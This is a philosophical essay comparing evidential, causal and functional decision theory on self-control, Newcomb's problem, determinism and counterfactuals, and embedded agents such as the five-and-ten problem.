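EDT looks worse in another of Yudkowsky's cases. A study finds that 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10 percent of people who don't. A second study finds that a gene causes both the abscesses and a tendency to chew gum. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk in both groups, but it is evidence that one has the gene. Most people think one should chew the gum, as CDT implies, but EDT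 seems to imply that one shouldn't.

### Bratman's objection

Bratman thinks that Ainslie's theory has a similar problem. *Faces of Intention* (Palma 2000), a review of Bratman's essays, illustrates the sort of case Bratman has in mind with a pianist who knows that wine at dinner will spoil her concert afterwards. She may see tonight's choice as a good predictor of what she will do on other nights. Bratman replies that Ainslie has to show more than this. If abstaining tonight is only evidence that she tends to abstain, and does not cause her to abstain later, she is reasoning like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

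When the woman faces three times the choice between 40 now and 100 in two days, waiting today is worthwhile only if her chance of waiting on each later occasion is at least 55 percentage points higher given that she waits today than given that she takes the 40.

Suppose there are two kinds of people. Steady people wait 90 percent of the time and impulsive people 10 percent, and she thinks she is equally likely to be either. If she waits today, she is 90 percent likely to be steady, so her chance of waiting on each later occasion is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. If she takes the 40, that chance is 18 percent. The difference of 64 percentage points is enough for EDT to recommend waiting. But today's choice does not change which kind of person she is. If it has no other influence on her later choices, the chance that matters for CDT is 50 percent whatever she does today.

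| | Wait for the 100 today | Take the 40 today |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 33.3 + 15.7 + 12.1 × 0.82 = 58.9 | 40 + 15.7 + 12.1 × 0.18 = 57.9 |
| CDT | 33.3 + 15.7 + 12.1 × 0.5 = 55.1 | 40 + 15.7 + 12.1 × 0.5 = 61.7 |

(The 15.7 is what she gets from taking the smaller reward on both later occasions, and waiting adds 12.1 to it.)

Bratman seems right about this version of the example. An impulsive woman who waits today gives up 6.7 and is just as impulsive tomorrow. She is like someone who gives up gum so as not to have the gene. CDT would favour waiting only if waiting today caused her later chances to rise by at least 55 points.

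### Remembered choices as causes

Ainslie can reply that today's choice does affect later ones, because the person choosing will remember it. He wrote in 1992 that people often don't know what they will choose, and that their best information is how they chose before. If someone has given in often enough to know that self-control is a problem, but not so often that she has lost hope, her current choice is likely to change what she expects of herself. Those expectations affect how much she has to lose the next time she is tempted. Each step causes the next, so a causal decision theorist can accept the reasoning.

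The size of the effect matters less in a long series of choices. If waiting today raises her chance of waiting on each later occasion by only 10 percentage points, she needs about 60 later choices to justify waiting today, or six months' worth at one every three days. Many diets and exercise plans involve far more choices than that, so a modest effect could be enough if it lasted. But it probably fades as newer memories replace the old one.

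Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, find Ainslie "elusive" about why one lapse makes another more likely. Expecting more of herself gives the woman more to lose only if even later choices depend on this one, so the difficulty about the last evening in June returns. A theorist can avoid it by assuming that the series never ends, but Bénabou and Tirole point out that there are then infinitely many self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, and the theory doesn't pick one.

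Those who argue for a link between choices draw some support from Kirby and Guastello's experiment with money. Among people who had preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days, a third switched to the larger sum once they knew that they would face the same choice four more times and could choose differently each time. Among those also told that their present choice best indicated their later ones, 46 percent switched, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. When one choice settled all five, 84 percent switched.

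These results show that thinking about a series can make people more patient, but they don't show why. A participant who hears that today's choice indicates later ones may take it as evidence of what she will do, or may think that waiting once will help her wait again. Researchers could tell one group that first choices only reveal what people are like and another that first choices change what people do later. If both groups became equally patient, that would suggest people reason more like evidential decision theorists.

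### Learning how strong one's will is

In Bénabou and Tirole's own explanation, people don't know how strong their will is and learn about it from their past choices. Suppose that on each morning of a weekend, a smoker can smoke as usual or try to go without. If she tries, she faces a craving in the afternoon and can hold out or give in. The payoffs below are invented but satisfy the model's conditions.

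| What she does that day | What it is worth in the long run |
|---|---|
| Smokes from the morning | 4 |
| Tries but gives in | 6 |
| Tries and holds out | 16, minus 6 for the craving, which is 10 |

The smoker would be better off trying not to smoke even if she were sure to fail. But in the morning the pleasure of smoking is near, so its value of 4 feels like 8. In the afternoon the craving is near, and its value of 6 feels like 6 if she is strong-willed but 11 if she is weak-willed.

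The reasoning runs backwards from Sunday.

1. On Sunday afternoon, holding out brings 10 more in later benefits than giving in. A strong-willed smoker holds out, because the craving costs her 6. A weak-willed one gives in, because it feels like 11.
2. On Sunday morning, the smoker doesn't know which she is. If r is her confidence that she is strong-willed, trying is worth 10r + 6(1 − r). This exceeds the 8 that smoking seems to offer only if r is above one half.
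3. On Saturday afternoon, a weak-willed smoker feels that holding out would cost her 1 more than it is worth. But if she gives in and remembers it on Sunday, she will know that she is weak and won't try. She will then get 4 on Sunday and not 6.
4. So if she began the weekend with r above one half, she holds out on Saturday whenever her chance of remembering a lapse is more than one half.

A smoker who starts with less confidence has a harder time, because she will try on Sunday only if a clean record from Saturday makes her more confident. If weak-willed people always held out on Saturday, she would learn nothing from a clean record, so they must sometimes fail. When her starting confidence r is 40 percent and she has an 80 percent chance of remembering a lapse, a weak-willed smoker holds out about 58 percent of the time.

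This largely answers Bratman. The smoker knows on Saturday that she will treat that day's choice as evidence on Sunday, so her choice influences what she does on Sunday by changing the evidence she will have. The confident smoker doesn't even learn about her will by abstaining on Saturday, since she would have abstained whether it was strong or weak, but abstaining still leads her to try on Sunday.

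But the weak-willed smoker benefits because she can't see her weakness in her record, and abstaining on Saturday only leads her to try again on Sunday, when she gives in to the craving. The model also assumes that she forgets exactly how strong the craving felt. If she remembered, she would learn nothing more from her behaviour. The assumption is plausible, since Bénabou and Tirole cite research showing that people recall pain and craving poorly and remember their own motives in a flattering way.

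The same mechanism can make people too strict, like the woman who runs on a sprained ankle. Bénabou and Tirole expect such compulsive behaviour to be more common when people have little confidence in themselves and can't easily check their excuses. They also argue that strict parents can leave a child with less self-control as an adult, because being made to behave well doesn't build the child's confidence.

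Bodner and Prelec had earlier proposed a related theory of self-signalling. In Bénabou and Tirole's summary, a person has preferences about her own tastes but doesn't fully know those tastes. She might enjoy thinking of herself as generous, and give money partly to convince herself that she is. The belief itself is the reward, even if no later choice depends on it. The two theories therefore differ about the last evening of a resolution. Someone who cares what the run shows about her still has a motive to go out, but someone who cares only about her future self-control does not.

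People sometimes act to produce good news. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky led participants to believe that how long they could keep their hands in cold water indicated whether they had a good or bad heart condition. Those who thought endurance was a good sign kept their hands in longer, and those who thought it was a bad sign took them out sooner. Keeping a hand in cold water doesn't improve a heart condition, so on CDT neither group had a reason to change what it did.

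### Reasons that tomorrow's self will share

Some philosophers, including Arif Ahmed, defend the evidential reading of self-control, on which the woman can have reason to resist today even if resisting causes nothing tomorrow. The example of steady and impulsive people is a poor basis for this reading. If she waits because of the evidential calculation, an impulsive person who did the same calculation would wait too, so her waiting no longer shows that she is steady. Abram Demski makes this complaint in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* about a case like the gum case, in which a lesion causes both smoking and disease. If people with the lesion follow EDT, they won't be inclined to smoke, which contradicts the assumption that they smoke more.

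A better evidential argument concerns her reasoning. If an argument persuades her to wait today, she learns that such arguments persuade her, and the same one will be available next time. That is good evidence about her later choices, and it doesn't depend on her being steady. The argument works only in an open-ended series. If there were three choices, she could foresee that it would fail at the third, because there would be no later choices to consider.

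Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the same idea. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has in effect worked out what the chooser's procedure will produce, so she should take only box B. In the chewing-gum case, whether the chooser has the gene for throat abscesses doesn't depend on her procedure, so she should chew the gum. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, gives the same results. If one procedure produces all three of the woman's choices between 40 and 100, she should compare always waiting with never waiting, so she should wait.

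People are probably not consistent enough for a choice's bearing on later choices to be a reason to make it. Someone may reason carefully on Monday, then come home angry on Tuesday and not reason at all. A decision procedure can also treat the last choice in a series differently from the others because it is given different information.

Some members of online forums report using timeless decision theory against temptation, and one says that he lost 100 pounds. They try to make each decision as if it would immediately bring the rewards of making it every time. These anecdotes come from people who chose to write about their success, so they don't show how many others tried and failed. One enthusiast concedes that his different moods have different aims, and that it is easy to argue that today's situation isn't like the others. He recommends a weaker rule, which assumes that each repetition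 makes the next about 10 percent easier. A causal decision theorist could follow that rule too, since it relies on a claim about habits. Another forum member warns that treating one missed trip to the gym as a verdict on all future trips can start a spiral of shame.

It also seems odd for a woman to forecast whether she will run tomorrow when the decision will be hers. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting that one will lose from deciding to lose by the kind of reasons one uses. A prediction rests on ordinary evidence that losing is likely. If the woman only predicts whether she will run, she leaves out what running would do for her, which she will have to consider when she decides. But she can't be sure that a decision she makes tonight will last until tomorrow, and if she knows this, she has good reason to make forecasts as well as plans.

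### Agents who can bind themselves

The woman wouldn't need any of these arguments if she could bind herself in advance. Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, contrasts two ways to deal with a foreseen temptation. A sophisticated chooser removes the tempting option beforehand, usually giving something up to do so. For example, she might agree to forfeit money if she misses a workout. A resolute chooser leaves the option open and keeps to her plan anyway. Ten days before the choice between 40 and 100, the woman would give up as much as 52.7 of the 100 to be sure of waiting, because at that point any later reward above 47.3 is worth more to her than the 40.

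It matters when she binds herself. At the moment of the first choice, her favorite plan is still to take the 40 today and wait later, so binding herself then would ensure that she waits later but give her no reason to wait now.

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne use a stranger case to show how valuable binding can be. As Meacham retells it, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is half the size of the one before, and the time between offers halves too. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. She can stay in Eden if she takes only finitely many pieces, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled, which is worth −10 to her.

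Each piece makes Eve a little better off, whichever others she takes, because adding one piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. She also thinks that taking one piece neither causes her to take others nor indicates that she will. On both CDT and EDT, she should therefore take every piece, and she ends up with −9. No single snack makes a dieter unhealthy either, but a dieter can usually treat eating one as a sign that she will eat others.

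Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's expulsion on her inability to bind herself, not on decision theory. If she could bind herself, she could commit to taking, say, the first twenty pieces and stopping. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: if a theory has a bad result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

The principle would also help causal decision theorists with Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky notes that a causal decision theorist who could irrevocably resolve to take only box B before the predictor made its prediction would do so, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put the million there. She would see no point in resolving beforehand to avoid gum. Temptation is more like Newcomb's problem than the gum case in this respect, because the woman would also want to bind herself. But she would do so because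 she expects her preferences to change, whereas someone facing the predictor may want the same thing throughout.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle and compares it to earlier attempts to excuse decision theories by appealing to mixed acts, such as letting a coin decide. He also distinguishes binding that gives an agent extra options, as when she hands her car keys to a friend, from binding that gives her extra willpower, so that she always carries out her plans. Only the extra options would help someone who always follows standard decision theory. If her plan requires an act that the theory forbids when the time comes, she won't perform it, however strong her will is. Holton's resolutions bind through willpower, so they need a different account of what it is rational to do.

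Bratman (2005) explores one such account, on which what it is rational to do in some cases of temptation depends mainly on a person's policy and not on how she ranks the options at the time. The woman would then have a reason to run that doesn't depend on what running shows about tomorrow or causes tomorrow. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, goes further and objects that under both CDT and EDT, agents should choose what is best from the standpoint of the moment of decision. He proposes that they instead follow the plan that would have been best from the beginning. Under that plan, someone facing Newcomb's problem should take one box.

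Under Greene's proposal, the woman should wait for the 100 every time, if the beginning is long enough before the first choice. But Greene says that theories of rationality answer the questions that remain once an agent's goals are fixed, and the woman's ranking of the rewards changes as the 40 approaches. Telling her to judge from the beginning assumes that her earlier ranking has more authority, and someone on the sofa might dispute that assumption.

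### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists have a well-known reply to the gum case. The gene presumably makes people chew gum by giving them a desire for it, and they can feel this desire, or "tickle", before they choose. A woman who feels it already has evidence that she carries the gene. Chewing gives her no further evidence, because the desire *screens off* the act from the gene, so she can chew and get the protection.

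Yudkowsky notes that proponents of the defence expect it to lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem too. If they are right, EDT and CDT agree in both cases. Critics have used models of how a person's beliefs change during deliberation to argue that introspection won't always remove the link. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues that introspection can remove it, given an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, though he describes his proposal as modest.

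The defence creates a problem for anyone who wants an evidential reason to resist temptation. Suppose the woman choosing between 40 and 100 feels such a strong pull towards the 40 that she can tell she is impulsive. Her chance of waiting on each later occasion is then 10 percent whether or not she waits today. The difference between p and q is zero, so on EDT she should take the 40. An evidential theorist who uses this defence in the gum case can't easily claim that what skipping dessert would show about one's character is a reason to skip it.

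Bénabou and Tirole's smoker still has a reason to resist. During Saturday's craving she feels that she is weak-willed (the "tickle"), so she learns nothing about herself by holding out. But by Sunday she will have forgotten the feeling and will have only her record to go on, so Saturday's choice will influence what she believes about herself then.

The answer depends on how well people know their own minds. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* argues that agents are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own probabilities, utilities and options. If so, a tickle, the felt inclination toward a choice, will often screen off only part of the link between that choice and later ones. The doctor who thought for thirty years that he cared about his patients no doubt felt something, but he didn't learn from that feeling what he was working for.

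A craving is a real event that a person can feel before she chooses, even if her values are only patterns in her choices. On a broad version of the pattern view, cravings and pangs of guilt are part of the pattern, and by noticing one, she can roughly predict what she is about to do. She can't do this when her choices come from moods and cues that she doesn't notice. Her choice may then be the first sign she gets of what she values.

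The pattern view also changes what an agent can learn from her choices. A 2009 lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare compares resisting temptation with the cold-water experiment. In the experiment, endurance was supposed to reflect a further fact, the condition of the heart. When someone refrains from smoking because she wants to see herself as a person who can refrain, her behaviour doesn't have to reflect any further state, because she really is refraining. Altruism may be different, since someone who helps others in order to think of himself as an altruist may not be one.

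On this view, tonight's run is part of what it is for the woman to value fitness, rather than a cause or just a symptom of it. That gives her a reason to go out tonight if she wants to be a runner for its own sake, but not much of one if she wants to be healthy in ten years. Her health depends on hundreds of other runs, and tonight's run doesn't make the others happen just by belonging to the same pattern.

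### Robots that don't know what they like

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski describes agents for whom the tickle defence can't work. Each is a robot with one part that holds its beliefs and another that makes its decisions. The decision-making part uses the robot's utility function, but the part that holds beliefs has no direct access to that function or to the decision process, so the robot can learn what it values only by observing its own actions.

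Half the robots love smoking and value it at 10. The rest value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not the robot smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots know all this, but not who is on the list.

On CDT, a smoke-lover should smoke, because smoking is worth 10 and doesn't change its chance of being on the list, which it thinks is one half. On EDT, smoking counts as evidence that the robot will be destroyed. If every robot occasionally smokes by accident, then by a commenter's calculation, smoke-lovers that follow EDT will smoke about one and a half times as often as they would by accident alone. At that rate, 60 percent of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, compared with about 50 percent of those that don't. Smoking therefore seems to raise a robot's chance of destruction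 by 10 points, which exactly cancels the pleasure. The smoke-lovers give up nearly all their smoking, but they are destroyed whether or not they smoke.

Demski takes this as evidence that CDT does better when agents can't account for everything that goes into their decisions. He admits the robots are badly designed, but thinks they are not a particularly bad model of one way people are ignorant of their values.

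A second commenter changed the payoffs so that CDT does worse. Smoking is now worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that will survive, because survivors become terribly ill. The other robots value smoking at −100, and not smoking is worth 0 to everyone. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be on the list. It smokes and gains 10. A smoke-lover that follows CDT puts its chance of being on the list at one half, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refuses. A third commenter thought refusing was right, since a robot with no other information about itself would be taking a terrible risk by smoking.

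The second commenter also found something odd in the calculations themselves. A smoke-lover allows that it may not be a smoke-lover, yet it uses a smoke-lover's utilities when it considers that possibility. To be consistent, it should average over what each kind of robot would want:

value of an act = P(smoke-lover) × (its value to a smoke-lover) + P(not) × (its value to the other kind)

Every robot would then make the same choice, so smoking would no longer be a sign of anything. With Demski's original payoffs, smoking is better by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, so all the robots smoke, including those that dislike it. That is reasonable if they have no idea what they like, but no one could discover their values from their choices.

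The woman who means to run could be in a similar position. Suppose she would be sorry to learn that she doesn't care about fitness. On EDT, she then has some reason to run tonight even if she doesn't care, because staying in would be a sign that she doesn't. Unlike the robots, she can notice whether the thought of running pleases her. A deeper difference is that her values may not be settled before she acts. The hunter's list was complete before any robot smoked, so no robot can get off it by abstaining. If the woman's values are also prior facts, running to avoid bad news is just as futile. But if they are patterns in her choices, or if she can create them by committing herself, running may help to make the good news true.

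## What would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise

Before she decides about tonight, the woman compares an evening on which she runs with one on which she stays in, only one of which will happen. Suppose she stays in, and that her values, tiredness and way of reasoning were together enough to keep her there. She could then have run only if her values, her reasoning, the events that led up to the evening, or the laws of nature had also been different.

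Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* uses a smaller example. If a reader had blinked once more during the last sentence, it seems obvious that the distant past would have been the same, and that the same laws of nature would have held. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together fix everything that happens, including blinks, so at least one of these claims is false.

CDT compares options using counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Most causal decision theorists evaluate these claims as David Lewis did. To find out what would have happened if the woman had run, they imagine a world with the same past as ours until shortly before seven, when a "small miracle" briefly breaks the laws of nature. Perhaps a neuron fires that did not in fact fire. She gets up, and events then follow the usual laws.

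### Betting on the past and on the laws

Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes Suzie, a determinist who must choose between two bets. Both are on the proposition that the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature determined that she would take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She should clearly take Bet 2. But CDT recommends Bet 1, because P is about the distant past, which she can't affect, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

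Ahmed's other case is a bet on the laws themselves. In Williamson and Sandgren's version (*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, 2021), a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true. She must end her paper by endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about being right. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, her options compare as follows:

| What is actually the case | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
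|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | Right | Right |
| L is true and she denies it | Wrong | Wrong |
| L is false | Wrong | Right |

The first row holds, though it looks absurd. If L is true and she endorses it, then L and the past determined that she would. She could have denied it only if a small miracle had occurred, in which case L would have been false and her denial correct. The second row follows in the same way. The third has exceptions, but Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Decision-making under determinism* that they are rare. Denying L never does worse and sometimes does better, so under CDT she may deny a theory she is almost sure of. If she thinks L has any chance of being false, then under CDT she should normally deny it.

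In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara repeats an example of Dorr's that suggests the fault lies in Lewis's account. In the example, Frank has spent his career defending L, which is true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, he would have spent his whole career defending something false.

### What to hold fixed

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that it is harder than it looks to find a better account of counterfactuals that lets causal decision theorists endorse the laws and still treat the past as beyond their influence. His proof covers every theory that values an option by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it, including EDT and the standard versions of CDT.

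Suppose an agent can endorse L by raising her hand. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with L, determines that she raises it. In a separate decision, she very much wants H to be true and would slightly prefer to keep her hand down. A causal decision theorist should say that she ought to keep it down, since she can't affect H. The proof needs two numbers:

a = the probability that L and H are both true, supposing she raises her hand

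d = the probability that H is true and L is false, supposing she keeps it down

For her to endorse L in the first decision, a must be greater than d, because L must be more likely to be true if she raises her hand than false if she doesn't. For her to keep her hand down in the second decision, however much she cares about H, raising it must not make H more probable. That requires a to be no greater than d, because H can be true while her hand is down only if L is false. No theory of this kind can meet both requirements.

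*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) proposes Selective Causal Decision Theory to handle Suzie's case. Under this theory, an agent first ignores any outcome that she knows would require a violation of the laws. For each option, she then adjusts her probabilities to cover only the remaining outcomes and calculates expected utility as usual. Suzie ignores winning $10 and losing $10, since each would require her to act against what the past and the laws determine. That leaves Bet 1 worth −$1 and Bet 2 worth $1. In Newcomb's problem, no law guarantees that the predictor is right, so the chooser ignores nothing and takes both boxes.

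This looks like EDT under another name, since Suzie seems to rule out the $10 because taking Bet 1 is evidence against P. Sandgren and Williamson reply that she rules it out because it is futile to try to bring about something she already believes the laws forbid. A more serious difficulty is how sure she has to be. If she must be certain, a 1 percent doubt about what P determines sends her back to Bet 1, and since hardly anyone is certain of a particular set of laws, the theory would almost never change CDT's advice. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and it is hard to see why 99 percent should count when 98.99 percent doesn't. Sandgren and Williamson don't settle how sure she must be. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also doubts that the theory can recommend two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.

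In *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), Boris Kment makes the choice between EDT and CDT depend on whether the agent believes that facts beyond her influence determine her act. James Joyce has instead argued that someone in Suzie's position faces no real decision, so CDT doesn't give her bad advice. But suppose Barbara is almost sure that the laws will make her take a bet and lose $100, while Ian is almost sure they will make him take it and win $200. Sandgren and Williamson point out that a decision theory should give them different advice.

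The bet on the laws needs a different repair. Williamson and Sandgren suggest considering impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same as ours and determine that the scientist endorses L, but she denies it anyway. Apart from that impossibility, the world is as much like ours as it can be. If L is true, it would then still be true if she denied it, so she should endorse it. This avoids Elga's proof, which assumes that she can't keep her hand down when L and H are both true. Williamson and Sandgren also offer a version without impossible worlds, in which she bets on whether L is true of the actual world, regardless of what would be true in other worlds.

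Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, aims to keep the laws and the initial conditions of the universe the same by holding fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz tests this with the case of someone who turns down a bet that the actual laws are violated. On Lewis's account, she would have won if she had accepted, because accepting would have required a miracle, which is a violation of those laws. McNamara thinks that what we hold fixed depends on which question is salient, so when someone asks whether the actual laws hold, we should consider only worlds where the answer is the same as in ours.

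Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* accepts that, under determinism, either the past or the laws would have been different if an agent had acted otherwise, though her act could not have caused the difference. I find this position the most straightforward, but it gives up the idea that an agent should care only about what she causes. The other repairs keep more of causal decision theory by adding a rule about what to hold fixed, but the argument for that rule depends partly on its verdicts in these cases.

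### Imagining a different way of reasoning

An agent can also imagine that she reasons differently, without asking what made her reasoning different. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) does this for Newcomb's problem by asking what would happen if the agent's decision theory were set to EDT or to CDT. With the usual prizes, her expected winnings are

$1,000 × P(she takes both boxes) + $1,000,000 × P(the predictor expects her to take only box B)

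If her decision theory has no effect on the prediction, she gets $1,000 more with CDT than with EDT. If it fully determines the prediction, she gets $1 million with EDT and $1,000 with CDT. In between, EDT does better on average when it raises the chance of the favourable prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A theory that chooses partly at random might do better still.

This calculation shows which theory it would be useful to have, but a causal decision theorist standing in front of the boxes can accept the result and still take both. The calculation is more useful to someone who is designing an agent or can still change how she makes decisions.

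(Researchers often build causal models in the way developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who thought that one could define counterfactuals only in a deterministic setting. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that he was wrong.)

### Agents inside the world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant examine a related problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They imagine Alexei playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can consider any sequence of button presses without asking what would make him press them, because he isn't part of the game. AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a learning agent, is in the same position. Such agents, which Demski and Garrabrant call "dualistic", stand outside their environment and have to be larger than it.

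Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she acts in, so she has to reason about her own workings too. If she learns enough about them, she may be able to predict what she will do. It is then unclear how she should reason about the option she won't take.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. A program that can read its own code has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take five, I get x, and if I take ten, I get y", then takes the note with the higher payoff in that sentence. In the logic it uses, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. Let S be the sentence "if I take five, I get $5, and if I take ten, I get $0".

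1. Suppose that S has a proof and that the program finds it before any rival.
2. The program sees that $5 is more than $0 and takes five.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take ten, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can work this out by reasoning about its own code.
5. Löb's theorem says that if a proof system of this kind can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", it can also prove S. So S has a proof.
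6. The program finds the proof and takes five.

Everything the program has proved is true, but it wrongly treats the second half of S as information about what taking ten would bring. That half is true only because the program doesn't take ten. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly argues that an agent can't judge an option by what it infers from having chosen it.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out a version of this argument and doubts that it is valid. The first step needs care because the outcome depends on the order in which the program searches for proofs. The program can also prove that taking ten yields $10, since that is how the notes work, and if it finds that proof first, it takes ten. Even so, Vladimir Slepnev has constructed an agent with a sound proof system that reasons its way to the $5.

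One remedy is the "chicken rule", under which a program that proves it won't take an option takes that option at once. A proof that it will leave the ten would then make it take the ten, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar remedy for agents that work with probabilities. They occasionally choose at random among all their options, which gives them some evidence about options they would normally avoid. But random acts can be a poor guide to deliberate ones. If the person offering the notes holds on to the ten whenever the program reaches for it at random, the program will learn that taking the ten yields nothing.

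*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the program compare copies of itself that differ only in this decision. The copy made to take ten gets $10, so the program takes ten. This works well here, but it leaves open whether, in Newcomb's problem, the program should imagine that the predictor examined the original or the altered copy.

### Two ways to avoid an impossible program

Jessica Taylor considers a robot that reads its own code, program A, and then acts. Suppose it takes a $10 note instead of a $5 note. Later it runs A again on the same information and gets the answer "ten". It may still say that it could have taken the $5 note. But for A to have answered "five", a fixed calculation would have had to come out differently, as if 7 plus 5 were 13. Taylor proposes two ways to avoid this problem.

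According to counterfactual non-realism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken the $5 note. Before acting, the robot hasn't worked out which note it will take, so as far as it knows, it could take either. It can still prove that taking the $5 note gets it $5 and taking the $10 note gets it $10, so it takes the $10 note. Afterwards it knows it took the $10 note, and any claim beginning "if I took the $5 note" becomes trivially true.

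This account describes deliberation without impossible worlds, but the options exist only relative to what an agent knows. An observer with a faster computer may already know that the robot will take ten. Taylor thinks this makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. The robot is also vulnerable to the five-and-ten problem, because it relies on the same kind of "if".

Taylor prefers the idea that a different act means a different program. If the robot had taken five, its code would have been some other program, B. Its programmers would have written B, and the robot would have read B when it looked at its code. Nothing in this imagined world is impossible, though its past differs from ours. The idea also blocks the bad proof about the notes, because a robot that imagines taking ten no longer assumes that it has the code from which it proved that it would take five.

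But many programs would take five. B might prefer smaller sums or choose at random, or it might match A except for a special instruction to take five on this occasion. Demski objects that these programs may belong to very different worlds. Suppose the robot has faced the same choice many times and always earned $10 by taking ten. It now imagines worlds in which a robot with that history takes five. In 90 percent of them, by its estimate, the choice is worth $5, but the other 10 percent are strange worlds in which it is worth $100. The average is

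0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $100 = $14.50

The robot therefore takes five, as if doing so would make it a luckier robot, and in the real world it gets $5. Taylor accepts that her proposal resembles EDT in this respect and that she hasn't fully worked it out.

She replies that Demski's alternative is stranger. If a robot built to maximise money takes a $5 note over a larger one, it is easier to believe that it wasn't really a money maximiser than that maximising money led it to take the $5. That seems right about what we would infer after seeing the robot's choice, but it doesn't settle which replacement program the robot should imagine when deciding.

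### Whether the agent's values would have been different

In Taylor's reply, the robot's values can change along with its choice. Whether the woman should imagine her own values changing depends on what values are.

On the prior-fact view, the agent can usually hold her values constant when she imagines choosing otherwise. A burst of energy just before seven could have sent her running tonight without her caring more about fitness than she does. Her values existed before that burst, so she can judge both evenings by them, as decision theory normally assumes. Holding values constant is less plausible when the imagined change is bigger. If the doctor who worked for his father's approval had left medicine at thirty, the best explanation might be that he no longer cared what his father thought.

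On the pattern view, the answer depends on how much of her conduct she imagines changing. One more run would take her from 55 evenings a year to 56, and an observer would describe her values the same way. If she imagines running every evening, she is imagining someone who values fitness more.

Taylor goes further and treats a utility function as a way of making sense of an agent's whole policy. A robot that takes the smaller note either has a different utility function or isn't maximising one at all. This seems to leave unclear which utility function the robot should use to compare the notes. Taylor answers that it uses a preliminary idea of its utility function, which its behaviour may not end up matching. Elga faces a similar complication. His agent has the same beliefs in both decisions but different values, so at least once she must be ignorant of her own values or wrong about them. He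 suggests that she may still be required to maximise expected utility.

On the commitment view, some of an agent's values remain the same and others depend on the choice. When Leila compares law with philosophy, her given reasons are the same for both. But she will value excitement more if she commits to philosophy and security more if she commits to law. She can expect to approve of either choice afterwards, so she can't use that approval to decide between them.

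### Predicting one's own choice

If Leila could predict which career she would choose, she might seem to have nothing left to decide. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn have argued that an agent can't assign probabilities to her own options while deliberating or, as Levi put it, that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Theorists often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds she would accept on it. But if someone offers the woman $100 if she runs tonight, she can win by running. The offer changes what she will do, so her response doesn't show how likely she previously thought she was to run. Levi also argues that if she were certain she would choose rationally, and knew which option was rational, she could no longer regard the others as possible, which would leave nothing for a theory of choice to recommend.

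Their rule would prevent the robot from becoming certain that it will take five. It would also rule out calculations like the one in which the woman works out how likely she is to resist temptation later, if she made it about the choice in front of her. It fits less easily with EDT's reliance on the probability of a state given an act, which is usually defined as

P(state given act) = P(state and act) / P(act)

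and this requires a probability for the act. An evidential decision theorist could follow Demski in treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that she doesn't need the fraction.

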